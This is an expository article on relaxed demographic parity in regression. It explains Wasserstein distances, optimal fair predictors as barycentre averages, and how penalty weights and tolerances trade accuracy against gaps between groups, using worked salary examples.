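# Relaxed demographic parity in regression: trading prediction accuracy against gaps between groups

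## What does it mean for predictions to be almost independent of group?

Regression models predict a number, such as a salary, the cost of an insurance claim or a first-year college grade. A model satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion, when its predictions are statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex or race, so that low, middling and high predictions occur in the same proportions in every group. Relaxed demographic parity allows some difference between groups, either penalizing it or limiting its size, in return for more accurate predictions.

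Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with salaries in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. A model receives a candidate's skills and sensitive group (the set of people who share a value of the protected attribute) and predicts what the market currently pays such a person. If the market pays one group less, an accurate model predicts less for that group. An employer who uses these predictions to set pay perpetuates the gap.

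Current systems show gaps of this kind. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four large language models for target salaries for job candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for the men, by amounts ranging from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, although part of that gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used ones like "empathetic".

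Both experiments hold qualifications fixed and change the signals of gender. Demographic parity instead compares the groups as they are, including any differences in experience or education, and counts every difference in predictions between them, whatever its cause. A model that never sees a name or a pronoun can therefore fail the test. A model can also pass while giving different predictions for two people from different groups with identical résumés.

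### Accuracy, and what fairness takes away from it

The usual measure of accuracy in regression is mean squared error, E[(Y − f)²], where Y is the true outcome, f is the prediction and E is the average over the population. The predictor with the lowest possible error predicts the average outcome, here earnings, among people with the same inputs. This is the unconstrained predictor, η. Group-aware predictors may use group membership as an input, unlike group-blind ones, so each setting has its own η.

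Any outcome equals η plus noise that averages to zero at every combination of inputs. Put that into the squared error, and the cross term between the noise and (η − f) averages to zero as well, which leaves

E[(Y − f)²] = E[noise²] + E[(f − η)²].

The noise term is the same for every predictor, so it doesn't affect which predictor is best, as Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) point out in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*. The second term, the excess risk, is the mean squared distance from the unconstrained predictor, and it measures the accuracy given up for fairness. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, define risk as this term alone. Anyone who knows η can compute how much accuracy an adjustment loses from the predictions before and after it, without observing any true outcomes. In practice, η has to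 be estimated with a trained model, which introduces some error.

### Parity for a number

With a yes/no decision, demographic parity is one comparison. If a bank approves 40% of applicants in one group, it must approve 40% in the other. A numerical prediction has no single approval rate, but it has a share of people above every conceivable cut-off, and strict demographic parity makes all of those shares equal at once. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, write the condition as

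P[f ≥ z | group a] = P[f ≥ z] for every group a and every cut-off z.

They care about scores because decision-makers often prefer a score to an automatic yes or no, and apply their own judgment afterwards. Under strict parity, a decision-maker who later picks any single cut-off selects the same share of each group.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, consider full parity natural for classification but often too restrictive for regression, because it can distort predictions in parts of the range where nobody had a fairness complaint and can substantially reduce accuracy. They note that EU and UK pay-reporting rules require medians and quartiles, not whole distributions.

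A much weaker requirement is that the groups have equal average predictions. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, divide fairness criteria for regression into those that compare expectations and those that compare whole distributions, each with an exact form and a form that allows a tolerance. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) uses the labels "weak" and "strong" demographic fairness. Equal distributions imply equal averages, but not the reverse, which is easy to overlook in applied work. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), for instance, measures demographic parity by the ratio of women's average premium to men's. That ratio is one if every woman pays 500 while half the men pay 200 and the other half pay 800.

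Some critics reject parity as a goal. When outcomes differ between groups, a perfect model violates parity, and *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* concludes that imposing parity then means choosing the wrong model. In insurance, equal premiums for groups with unequal risks make the lower-risk group subsidise the higher-risk one. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) prefers a criterion called sufficiency, under which people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whatever their group. Parity and sufficiency cannot both hold unless group has no influence on claims. If both held, the two groups would pay the same spread of premiums, and each premium would correspond to the same expected claims in both, so the groups' average claims would have to be equal.

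I doubt that mathematics can settle this dispute, because it depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcome. Insurance claims are losses that somebody actually suffered, but market salaries partly reflect employers' past decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, predicting salaries accurately does little to justify the predictions.

### Eight people

In a simple example, groups A and B have four members each, so each group makes up half the population (p1 = p2 = 1/2). The unconstrained predictor gives the values 2, 4, 7 and 10 for group A and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for group B. These could be salaries in tens of thousands of dollars.

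| Position within group | Group A | Group B | Rank gap | Squared rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Highest | 10 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| Average | 5.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 14.25 |

These predictions are far from independent of group, because anyone with a prediction of 7 or more belongs to A and anyone with a prediction of 1 belongs to B.

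The table compares people by within-group rank, the share of a person's own group whose predictions are no higher than that person's. The member of B with a prediction of 3 has rank 0.75. The quantile function Q converts a rank to a prediction. For each group, Q(u) is the smallest value such that at least a share u of the group has predictions at or below it. At u = 0.75, Q is 7 for group A and 3 for group B. The difference of 4 is the rank gap at that rank. Since ranks are shares, the comparison also works for groups of unequal size. The two distributions of predictions are identical exactly when the rank gap is zero at every rank.

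A list of rank gaps is still a list, and an optimiser needs one number. The commonest ways to get one are these.

| Distance between groups | Definition | Value for the eight people |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | average absolute rank gap | 3.25 |
| W2 | root-mean-square rank gap | √14.25 ≈ 3.77 |
| W-infinity | largest absolute rank gap | 6 |
| Total variation | share of one group's predictions that cannot be paired with identical predictions in the other | 0.5 |
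| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups below the cut-off | 0.5 |

The first three are Wasserstein distances. D denotes the W2 distance between the groups' unconstrained predictions, and here D ≈ 3.77.

Wasserstein distances come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. In general, squared W2 is the smallest average squared difference between paired members of A and B, over all possible pairings, not only those by rank. On a line, matching equal ranks always gives this minimum. For example, swapping the partners of A's top two, so that 10 goes with 3 and 7 with 4, raises the sum of squared differences for those two pairs from 36 + 16 = 52 to 49 + 9 = 58.

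Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that total variation fits the same scheme with a different cost. The cost of a pair is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they differ by any amount. In the example, the 2 and the 4 in group A have exact counterparts in B, but the 7 and the 10 do not, so total variation is 0.5. Because the cost ignores how far apart two predictions are, raising A's top prediction from 10 to 100 leaves total variation at 0.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance also stays the same, while W2 jumps to about 48. If A instead keeps its original predictions and every prediction in B rises by 0.01, no exact matches remain and total variation doubles to 1, although W2 falls by less than 0.01 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance does not change. Chzhen and Schreuder regard this sensitivity to tiny changes as the main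 drawback of total variation.

### How much of the gap is a gap in averages?

Squared W2 has a convenient property that separates a difference in level from everything else. Write each rank gap as the average gap plus a remainder. For the eight people the average gap is 3.25 and the remainders are −2.25, −1.25, 0.75 and 2.75. The remainders sum to zero, so when one squares and averages, the cross term disappears:

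14.25 = 3.25² + (2.25² + 1.25² + 0.75² + 2.75²)/4 ≈ 10.56 + 3.69.

About three quarters of the squared distance comes from the difference in means and one quarter from the shapes of the two distributions. In general, squared W2 equals the squared difference in means plus the squared W2 between the two distributions after centring each on its own mean. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the identity in this form.

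Correcting only the averages leaves the 3.69. Adding 3.25 to each prediction in B gives 4.25, 5.25, 6.25 and 7.25, so both groups now average 5.75. But at a cut-off of 8, one person from A is still above the line and nobody from B is, while at a cut-off of 4.1, all of B is above it but only half of A. The W2 distance has dropped from 3.77 to 1.92, a real improvement but still well short of parity.

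*Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) proves that the 3.69 is the sum of the squared difference between the standard deviations and a term that is zero when the distributions differ only in mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is 3.03 in group A and 1.12 in group B. The squared difference is 3.66, so the difference in spread accounts for all but 0.03 of the 3.69. Group B's predictions are both lower and closer together, so nobody in B gets a high one.

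### A price or a limit

Everything is now in place to state what an almost-fair predictor is. The first version puts a price on the difference between groups. Generali Lince and colleagues look for the predictor f that minimises

E[(f − η)²] + λ · U(f).

The first term is the excess risk. The second term penalizes U(f), which measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between the two groups. For a group-aware predictor, U(f) can be the squared W2 distance or the total variation distance between the two distributions. The penalty weight λ sets how much excess risk is acceptable for each unit of reduction in U(f). When λ = 0, only accuracy counts and the solution is η. As λ grows without limit, so does the penalty on any remaining difference, and the solution approaches the best predictor under strict parity.

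For the eight people, with squared W2 as the penalty, leaving the predictions alone gives a total of 0 + 14.25λ. Lowering every prediction in A by 1.625 and raising every prediction in B by the same amount makes the averages equal. The excess risk is then 1.625² ≈ 2.64, and the total is 2.64 + 3.69λ, which is lower than the first total when λ exceeds 0.25. Neither option is the best available at that weight, but comparing them shows how λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and the gap between groups. Excess risk and squared W2 are both in squared units of salary, so here λ has no units and does not change if one switches from dollars to euros. Total variation is a share, so with that penalty λ must be in squared units of salary, and a weight of 0.25 means something different in each currency.

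The second version sets a limit. Wang and colleagues minimise the prediction loss, which under squared error amounts to minimising the excess risk, subject to the condition

W(group i, group j) ≤ ε for every pair of groups,

where W is W1, W2 or W-infinity and ε is the tolerance. Setting ε = 0 gives strict parity. The tolerance is in the units of the prediction, so it is fairly easy to explain to an outsider: with W-infinity and ε = 1, people at the same rank in the two groups may differ by at most 10,000 dollars. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier put their tolerance on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, so that each group's share above any cut-off could differ from the overall share by no more than a set amount.

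Whether a tolerance of 1 is strict or lax depends on the size of the original gap. It therefore often helps to report the share of the gap that remains, κ, which is the W2 distance after adjustment divided by D. In the example, κ = 0.5 means a remaining distance of about 1.89. Chzhen and Schreuder also use a relative limit, but they apply it to the weighted average of the squared W2 distances from each group to the barycentre, the single distribution that minimises this average. With two groups, that average equals p1 · p2 times the squared W2 distance between them, so their parameter α equals κ². An α of 0.5 therefore leaves about 71% of the distance, although it is easy to misread as leaving half.

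If a predictor is optimal for some positive weight λ and leaves a distance d between the groups, it is also optimal under the tolerance ε = d. Any other predictor that stayed within d and had a lower excess risk would also have a lower penalised total, so the first predictor would not be the minimiser.

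## What does strict demographic parity cost in accuracy?

Many predictors satisfy strict parity, including one that gives everybody the same number, so the task is to find the one that loses the least accuracy. Under squared error, and with group membership available at prediction time, a short recipe produces it. Find the person's rank within their own group, look up the unconstrained prediction at that rank in each group, and average those predictions, using the groups' population shares as weights. For two groups,

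f = p1 · Q1(u) + p2 · Q2(u),

where u is the person's within-group rank and Q1 and Q2 are the two groups' quantile functions.

For the eight people, the common predictions are 1.5, 3, 5 and 7. The highest-ranked member of A drops from 10 to 7, and the highest-ranked member of B rises from 4 to 7. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and Chzhen and colleagues independently published proofs of this result about a month apart. Chzhen and colleagues interpret it to mean that two candidates who rank equally on market salary within their own groups should get the same pay.

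### Why the barycentre appears

Suppose that some predictor f satisfies strict parity. Its predictions then follow a single distribution, ν, in both groups. Each member of A has an unconstrained prediction and a prediction from f, so f in effect pairs A's unconstrained predictions with values from ν. No pairing can have a mean squared difference below squared W2, so the average squared change within A is at least W2²(A, ν). The same argument applies to B:

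excess risk ≥ p1 · W2²(A, ν) + p2 · W2²(B, ν).

The barycentre minimises the right-hand side, so no strictly fair predictor can have an excess risk below that minimum.

It remains to find the barycentre and to show that a predictor can reach the bound. Because W2 compares equal ranks, the right-hand side is an average over ranks, and one can minimise it at each rank separately. At rank u, the problem is to choose the number q that minimises

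p1 · (Q1(u) − q)² + p2 · (Q2(u) − q)².

The best q is the weighted average in the recipe. Group 1 then moves by p2 times the rank gap and group 2 by p1 times the rank gap, which leaves

p1 · (p2 · gap)² + p2 · (p1 · gap)² = p1 · p2 · gap²,

since p1 + p2 = 1. The choices at different ranks never conflict, because both quantile functions rise with rank and so does their weighted average. Averaging the squared gaps over all ranks gives the cost of strict parity:

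excess risk = p1 · p2 · D².

For the eight people, this is 14.25/4 ≈ 3.56. Its square root is 1.89, so the typical prediction changes by about 18,900 dollars. Doubling every rank gap would quadruple the accuracy loss. With more than two groups, the accuracy loss is calculated by multiplying each pair's squared W2 distance by both groups' shares, then adding the results for all pairs.

Other ways of reaching strict parity lose more accuracy. Wang and colleagues derive an identity that splits the loss into one part for the gap between groups and another for their weighted average. It implies that giving the groups any common distribution other than the barycentre adds that distribution's squared W2 distance from the barycentre to the 3.56.

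| Strictly fair predictions for the eight people | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Barycentre: 1.5, 3, 5, 7 in each group | 3.56 |
| Each group spread over the pooled predictions 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 7, 10 | 5.13 |
| B raised to A's predictions: 2, 4, 7, 10 in each group | 7.13 |
| Everyone gets the overall average, 4.125 | 7.86 |

The pooled distribution is too spread out to be a good target, though it may seem neutral because it is what the whole population receives before any adjustment. It keeps A's 10 and B's 1, and using it as the target moves members of both groups towards those extremes.

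### Equal averages are cheaper

Moving each group's predictions 1.625 towards the other's equalises only the averages and raises the mean squared error by 2.64. No other way of equalising the averages raises it less, because a group whose average moves by 1.625 must have a mean squared change of at least 1.625². Full parity adds another 0.92, or 35% more. These increases are each a quarter of the corresponding part of squared W2 given earlier, which was 10.56 for the difference in averages and 3.69 for the difference in shape.

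When the predictions in both groups follow normal distributions, the formula becomes

excess risk = p1 · p2 · [(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²].

The adjustment is then simple: it only shifts and rescales each group's predictions. In *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) study a linear regression of this kind and find that the best fair predictor is still linear within each group. In the same example, a linear predictor that doesn't use group membership can satisfy parity only if it is constant.

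### Ties

Both proofs assume that each group's unconstrained predictions have a density, which rules out atoms, single values that a positive share of the group receives. Atoms are common in practice because a decision tree predicts the same number for everyone in the same leaf.

The difficulty appears in an example with two groups of equal size, A and B. The unconstrained predictor gives 5 to everyone in A, and in B it gives 3 to one half and 7 to the other. The barycentre has half of each group at 4 and half at 6. In B, 3 becomes 4 and 7 becomes 6. But if A's members are identical in all their inputs, no fixed rule can send half of them to 4 and the other half to 6. Tossing a coin for each member can produce this split, and the excess risk is then 1, as the formula gives. Without the coin toss, everyone in A must receive the same number, so parity requires everyone in B to receive it too.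 The best choice is 5, which doubles the excess risk to 2.

Le Gouic and colleagues extend their result to atoms by allowing random predictions of this sort. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a very small random number to every prediction, such as one between −0.00001 and 0.00001. Neither method loses much accuracy, but both can give two identical members of the same group noticeably different predictions, which is awkward for a method meant to be fair. The example of eight people avoids this problem, even though each of their values is technically an atom, because the two groups are the same size. Each rank in one group matches exactly one rank in the other, so nobody needs a random prediction.

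### Which group moves?

At each rank, strict parity moves a group's prediction by a fraction of the gap equal to the other group's share of the population, so the smaller group's predictions move more. Suppose B makes up 5% of the population and A 95%, with the same predictions as before. At the third rank, where A's prediction is 7 and B's is 3, both become 0.95 · 7 + 0.05 · 3 = 6.8. B's prediction rises by 3.8, or 95% of the gap, and A's falls by 0.2.

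The total loss of accuracy is only 0.0475 · 14.25 ≈ 0.68, less than a fifth of the loss with equal groups. But the changes are concentrated in B, where the average squared change is 12.86, compared with 0.04 in A. If the predictions set salaries, B's members get a large raise. If they are forecasts of medical need, and the recorded outcomes are right, strict parity makes the forecasts much worse for the minority while the overall error barely changes. Strict parity can also lower the minority's predictions. If A were the 5% minority, the prediction for its highest-ranked member would fall from 10 to 4.3.

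Chzhen and colleagues use the recipe to calculate how much extra pay fairness requires. For one person from each group at the same rank, the extra is (p2 − p1) times the amount by which group 2's salary exceeds group 1's. Here the pair's total pay rises from 3 + 7 = 10 to 13.6. It rises because one person from each group is far from a representative sample. For 5 people from B and 95 from A, the total is 680 both before and after. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the average prediction never changes when the weights are the population shares.

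They also allow other weights because they think the choice depends on the application and its social context. For the case with 5% in B, three natural choices of weights give very different results.

| Weights in the average | B moves | A moves | Excess risk | Average prediction (5.59 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 95% of the gap | 5% of the gap | 0.68 | 5.59 |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 3.56 | 4.13 |
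| Inverse of the shares | 5% | 95% | 12.22 | 2.66 |

All three achieve strict parity. Equal weights cut the total salary bill by 26% here, almost entirely at the expense of A, though they may sound more even-handed. Weighting by population share minimises squared error over the whole population, but that does not settle whose predictions ought to change.

The adjustment preserves the order of predictions within each group but can change it between groups. Among the original eight, one member of A and one member of B both have an unconstrained prediction of 4. The member of A ranks second from the bottom in that group and gets 3, while the member of B ranks highest in that group and gets 7. Anyone who thinks equal predicted market value should mean equal pay will object, but the objection is to demographic parity itself, since the recipe is only the way to achieve it with the smallest loss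 of accuracy.

### Other measures of error

Squared error suits predictions of averages. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, extend the result to a wide range of losses, where a loss is the penalty for predicting q when the outcome turns out to be y. They assume that the inputs affect the distribution of the outcome only through a single score z. Let C(z, q) be the expected loss from predicting q for someone with score z. If a higher score always increases the benefit of raising the prediction, then matching equal ranks is still optimal. (Formally, the mixed second derivative of C with respect to z and q must be negative.) The common prediction at rank u is whatever number q minimises

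p1 · C(Q1(u), q) + p2 · C(Q2(u), q).

For squared error, this again gives the weighted average, as it does for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. In Poisson regression, which models counts such as the number of insurance claims, the solution is the weighted average of the two expected counts.

With absolute error, the best common prediction at each rank is the median of the two groups' pooled outcomes at that rank, which in general has no formula. Switching from squared to absolute error can also alter how much each group's predictions change. For example, if the predictions at some rank are 7 for a group with 60% of the population and 3 for a group with 40%, squared error gives a common prediction of 5.4. If outcomes vary only a little around their predictions, absolute error gives one close to 7, because more than half of the pooled outcomes lie near 7. The larger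 group's prediction then hardly changes, while the smaller group's rises by almost 4, even though the groups are similar in size.

When no formula gives the common predictions, Feng and colleagues estimate them from data. They fit a model for each group, convert its predictions to within-group ranks, and then fit one non-decreasing curve from rank to outcome across all groups. This gives parity because ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group and the same curve applies to everyone. They tested the method on quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome, using data on violent crime in 1,994 US communities. It had lower loss than an earlier method for finding the fair predictor closest in squared distance to the ordinary one. One plausible reason is that the closest predictor in squared distance need not be the best one under a different loss.

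In a simulation with Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does, strict parity increased the loss clearly more when the gap between two equally sized groups was 5 than when it was 1. Under squared error, the formula would give increases of 0.25 for a gap of 1 and 6.25 for a gap of 5.

### Is the measured cost a real loss?

Excess risk measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against one group, a predictor can match them less closely while predicting the true outcomes more accurately.

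Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and have the same distribution of true outcomes: 4, 6, 8 and 10. The records are correct for A but 2 too low for everyone in B. For simplicity, suppose also that the inputs determine the recorded outcomes exactly, so the unconstrained predictor reproduces the records.

| Predictor | Predictions for A | Predictions for B | Mean squared error against the records | Mean squared error against the truth |
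|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Strict parity | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B raised to A's level | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 0 |

To an analyst who has only the records, strict parity appears to raise the error from 0 to 1, but measured against the true values, it lowers the error from 2 to 1. Some error remains because the recipe averages A's correct values with B's incorrect ones, which makes every prediction 1 too low. Raising B's predictions to A's level removes the error, yet it looks like the worst of the three options when measured against the records. It also requires knowing which group's records to trust, which the analyst can't learn from parity alone.

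The example assumes that the groups truly have the same outcomes. More generally, let B's true outcomes be lower than A's by t at every rank, and let the records understate B's outcomes by a further b. The recorded gap is t + b, and strict parity changes the mean squared error against the truth by

p1 · p2 · (t + b) · (t − b).

When b = 0, this is the ordinary cost, p1 · p2 · t². When t = 0 and b = 2, with equal groups, it is −1, as in the table. Strict parity therefore brings predictions closer to the truth when more than half of the recorded gap is recording bias, and further away when less than half is, but b has usually not been measured. Group sizes affect how much the error changes but not whether it rises or falls.

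The calculation also assumes that the bias doesn't change the order within B. If managers underrate some members of B and not others, the ranks are wrong, and matching ranks across groups cannot correct them.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies yes/no decisions when the training data misrepresent a disadvantaged group, either because some of its successful members are missing or because some are labeled as failures. In one example, a third of the true labels disagree with the best possible classifier, and only a third of the disadvantaged group's successes remain in the data. Among the group members whom that classifier would accept, recorded failures then outnumber successes by three to two, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects the whole group. A fairness constraint can prevent this and recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true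 population.

Equal opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates among people who succeed, is the constraint that works most widely in their analysis. Demographic parity works under narrower conditions. When successful members of a group are missing from the data, the best classifier accepts a smaller share of that group in the biased data than it would in reality, so it can fail a parity test on the biased data. Mislabelling alone does not create this problem. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) proves that cut-offs chosen to satisfy parity on data with mislabelled outcomes still satisfy it on correct data, because the parity condition does not use the outcomes.

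Blum and Stangl assume that both groups truly succeed at the same rate. They accept that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ sharply between groups that commit them at similar rates.

### When groups differ for accepted reasons

The opposite objection is that much of a recorded gap may be real and legitimate. Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that 75% of A but only 25% of B is experienced. In both groups, experienced workers earn 8 and inexperienced workers earn 4. Strict parity gives 4 to the lowest quarter of each group, 6 to the middle half and 8 to the top quarter. Two thirds of A's experienced workers drop to 6, while two thirds of B's inexperienced workers rise to 6. The excess risk is 2, even though equally experienced workers earned the same in both groups.

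Conditional demographic parity avoids this by comparing only people who match on features that the user accepts as legitimate reasons for a difference. Predictions must have the same distribution in every group at each level of those features. If experience is the accepted feature, the unconstrained predictions already meet this requirement, so imposing it does not reduce accuracy.

Overall parity can also hide differences that conditional parity would expose, so neither criterion is simply a weaker form of the other. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves 50% of men and 50% of women, even though men's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher at each of three income levels. The totals match only because 60% of the women and 10% of the men have high incomes.

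For a group-aware predictor, the strict-parity method can be applied within each level of the accepted features: rank people within their group, then average the groups' predictions at equal ranks. The total loss in accuracy is the average of the losses at each level, weighted by population. This works well with three income levels but badly with three hundred, because many levels will contain too few people to estimate a distribution. Ghassemi and colleagues instead train a single model on all the data, with a penalty on the distances between groups within levels. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also starts from the strict-parity result, but applies it to fairness criteria that depend on causal relationships.

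Ghassemi and colleagues leave the user to decide which features to accept, and this decision is difficult. If an employer has long promoted men ahead of equally good women, conditioning on seniority treats the effect of that discrimination as a legitimate reason for unequal pay. Leaving seniority out treats every difference in experience as unfair, including differences the employer did not cause. If the user accepts every input, conditional parity only requires equal predictions for people from different groups whose other inputs are identical, and the rest of the gap remains.

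## What does the penalty weight do to predictions and accuracy?

Strict parity removes the whole gap between two groups and costs p1 · p2 · D² in accuracy. Relaxed parity removes part of the gap for part of the cost. With a squared W2 penalty and a group-aware predictor, the best compromise is an average of two predictions for the same person, the unconstrained one (η) and the strictly fair one (f0):

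f = κ · η + (1 − κ) · f0, with κ = p1 · p2 / (p1 · p2 + λ).

Here κ is the share of the gap between groups that remains. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the penalty weight λ grows. Chzhen and Schreuder proved that the best relaxed predictors have this form, and Generali Lince and colleagues give this formula for κ.

### Why only the gap should shrink

Suppose that some predictor gives group A the distribution of predictions ν1 and group B the distribution ν2. As under strict parity, the mean squared change within a group is at least the squared W2 distance between its old and new distributions. The penalised total is therefore at least

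p1 · W2²(A, ν1) + p2 · W2²(B, ν2) + λ · W2²(ν1, ν2).

All three distances compare equal ranks, so the minimisation again splits into a separate problem at each rank. If the original predictions at some rank are Q1 and Q2, the task is to choose new ones, q1 and q2, that minimise

p1 · (Q1 − q1)² + p2 · (Q2 − q2)² + λ · (q1 − q2)².

This is easier to solve in terms of the pair's weighted average and its gap. Let M = p1 · Q1 + p2 · Q2 and G = Q1 − Q2 for the original pair, and let m and g be the same quantities for the new pair. The identity that Wang and colleagues derive then reads

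p1 · (Q1 − q1)² + p2 · (Q2 − q2)² = (M − m)² + p1 · p2 · (G − g)².

At the third rank in the running example, the predictions are 7 for group A and 3 for group B. Moving them to 6 and 4 cuts the gap from 4 to 2, keeps the average at 5, and raises the mean squared error at that rank by 0.25 · 2² = 1. Lowering only A's prediction to 5 cuts the gap by the same amount, but it also moves the average from 5 to 4, which adds another 1 to the error, for a total increase of 2.

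The penalty depends on g alone, so changing the weighted average costs accuracy without making the predictions any fairer. The best choice keeps m = M and minimises what is left:

p1 · p2 · (G − g)² + λ · g².

Setting the derivative to zero gives p1 · p2 · (G − g) = λ · g, so g = κ · G with the κ above. Since κ does not depend on G, every rank gap shrinks by the same proportion. Distances other than W2 reduce the gaps unevenly.

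The new predictions are q1 = M + p2 · κ · G and q2 = M − p1 · κ · G. M is the strictly fair prediction at that rank, so each of these is the average of η and f0 in the formula. Both rise with rank, which means that everyone keeps their place within their own group and that the predictor reaches the lower bound. Substituting g = κ · G into the loss and averaging over ranks gives the cost:

excess risk = (1 − κ)² · p1 · p2 · D².

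### The eight people at three weights

For the eight people, p1 · p2 = 0.25, so λ = 0.25 gives κ = 0.5, and everyone's prediction moves halfway to the strictly fair one.

| Position within group | A: before | A: λ = 0.25 | A: strict | B: before | B: λ = 0.25 | B: strict | Rank gap at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
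| Third | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Highest | 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 3 |

The excess risk is 0.89 and the remaining squared W2 distance is 3.56, so the penalised total is 0.89 + 0.25 · 3.56 = 1.78. Either leaving the predictions unchanged or equalising only the group averages gives a total of 3.56 at this weight, twice as much.

Larger weights leave less of the gap but cost more accuracy.

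| λ | Share of the gap kept (κ) | W2 distance left | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.89 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 3.56 |

Each halving of the gap requires doubling λ + p1 · p2, so the weight λ must increase by a larger amount each time. Reducing the gap to 1% of its original size takes a weight of 24.75.

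Relaxation also reduces the side effects of strict parity on individuals. Under strict parity, the two people who both start with a prediction of 4 end up with 3 and 7. At κ = 0.5, they get 3.5 and 5.5. The difference between their predictions is 4 · (1 − κ), so any reduction in the gap between groups creates some difference between these two people.

Reversing the order of two predictions takes a larger penalty weight. Without a penalty, the prediction is 7 for group A's third-ranked member and 4 for group B's highest-ranked member. Under strict parity, the predictions are 5 and 7, so B's member ranks higher. At κ = 0.5 they are 6 and 5.5, which keeps the original order, but at κ = 0.25 they are 5.5 and 6.25, which reverses it. The order switches at κ = 0.4, or λ = 0.375.

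Changing the weight doesn't require a new model. Once a user has η and f0 for each person, any compromise is a weighted average of those two numbers. Chzhen and Schreuder note that averaging two compromises gives another one. For example, an equal mix of the predictors with κ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1 is the best predictor for κ = 0.3.

Consider a linear regression in which each group has its own intercept, both groups share the same slopes, and the other inputs have the same distribution in both groups. The best relaxed predictor changes only the intercepts. With equally large groups and intercepts of 5 and 3, κ = 0.5 gives intercepts of 4.5 and 3.5.

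### The same weight is stricter when one group is small

Suppose again that B makes up 5% of the population and A 95%, and that each group's predictions are the same as before. Then p1 · p2 is 0.0475, and a weight of 0.25 gives κ = 0.0475/0.2975 ≈ 0.16. This weight therefore removes about 84% of the gap, compared with half when the groups are equal in size.

This is because closing the gap reduces accuracy less when one group is small, while the penalty for a given gap is the same whatever the group sizes. Keeping half of the gap would require lowering the weight to 0.0475.

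Group shares thus affect the minority by changing both how much of the gap closes and how far each group's predictions move to close it. At the third rank, with λ = 0.25 and equal groups, B's prediction rises from 3 to 4 and A's falls from 7 to 6. With 5% in B, B's prediction rises to 6.19 and A's falls only to 6.83. An employer that tuned λ in an office with equal numbers of men and women, then used the same value in one where women are 5% of staff, would get a much stricter policy.

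Chzhen and Schreuder avoid this by penalising p1 · p2 · W2² instead of W2². The group shares then cancel, and κ = 1/(1 + λ) for any two groups. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that one weight can be converted into the other by dividing by p1 · p2. But the same weight can mean quite different policies under the two penalties. A weight of 1 keeps half of the gap in Chzhen and Schreuder's version. With the plain squared W2 penalty, it keeps 20% if the groups are equal in size and less than 5% if one of them has a 5% share. A reported λ therefore means little without the exact penalty and, for the plain version, the group shares.

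Both conventions involve a judgement about how much group size should matter. The plain penalty treats a given gap as equally serious whatever the size of the minority, so it pushes predictions further towards parity when doing so loses little accuracy. Weighting by p1 · p2 makes a gap count for less when it affects a small group, and someone mainly concerned about that group may not want this.

### From a weight to a tolerance

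A limit on the W2 distance leads to the same family of predictors. If the tolerance ε is at least D, the unconstrained predictor already complies and nothing changes. Otherwise Wang and colleagues show that the best predictor multiplies every rank gap by ε/D, so κ = ε/D. Equating the two expressions for κ gives the weight that corresponds to a tolerance:

λ = p1 · p2 · (D/ε − 1), with excess risk p1 · p2 · (D − ε)².

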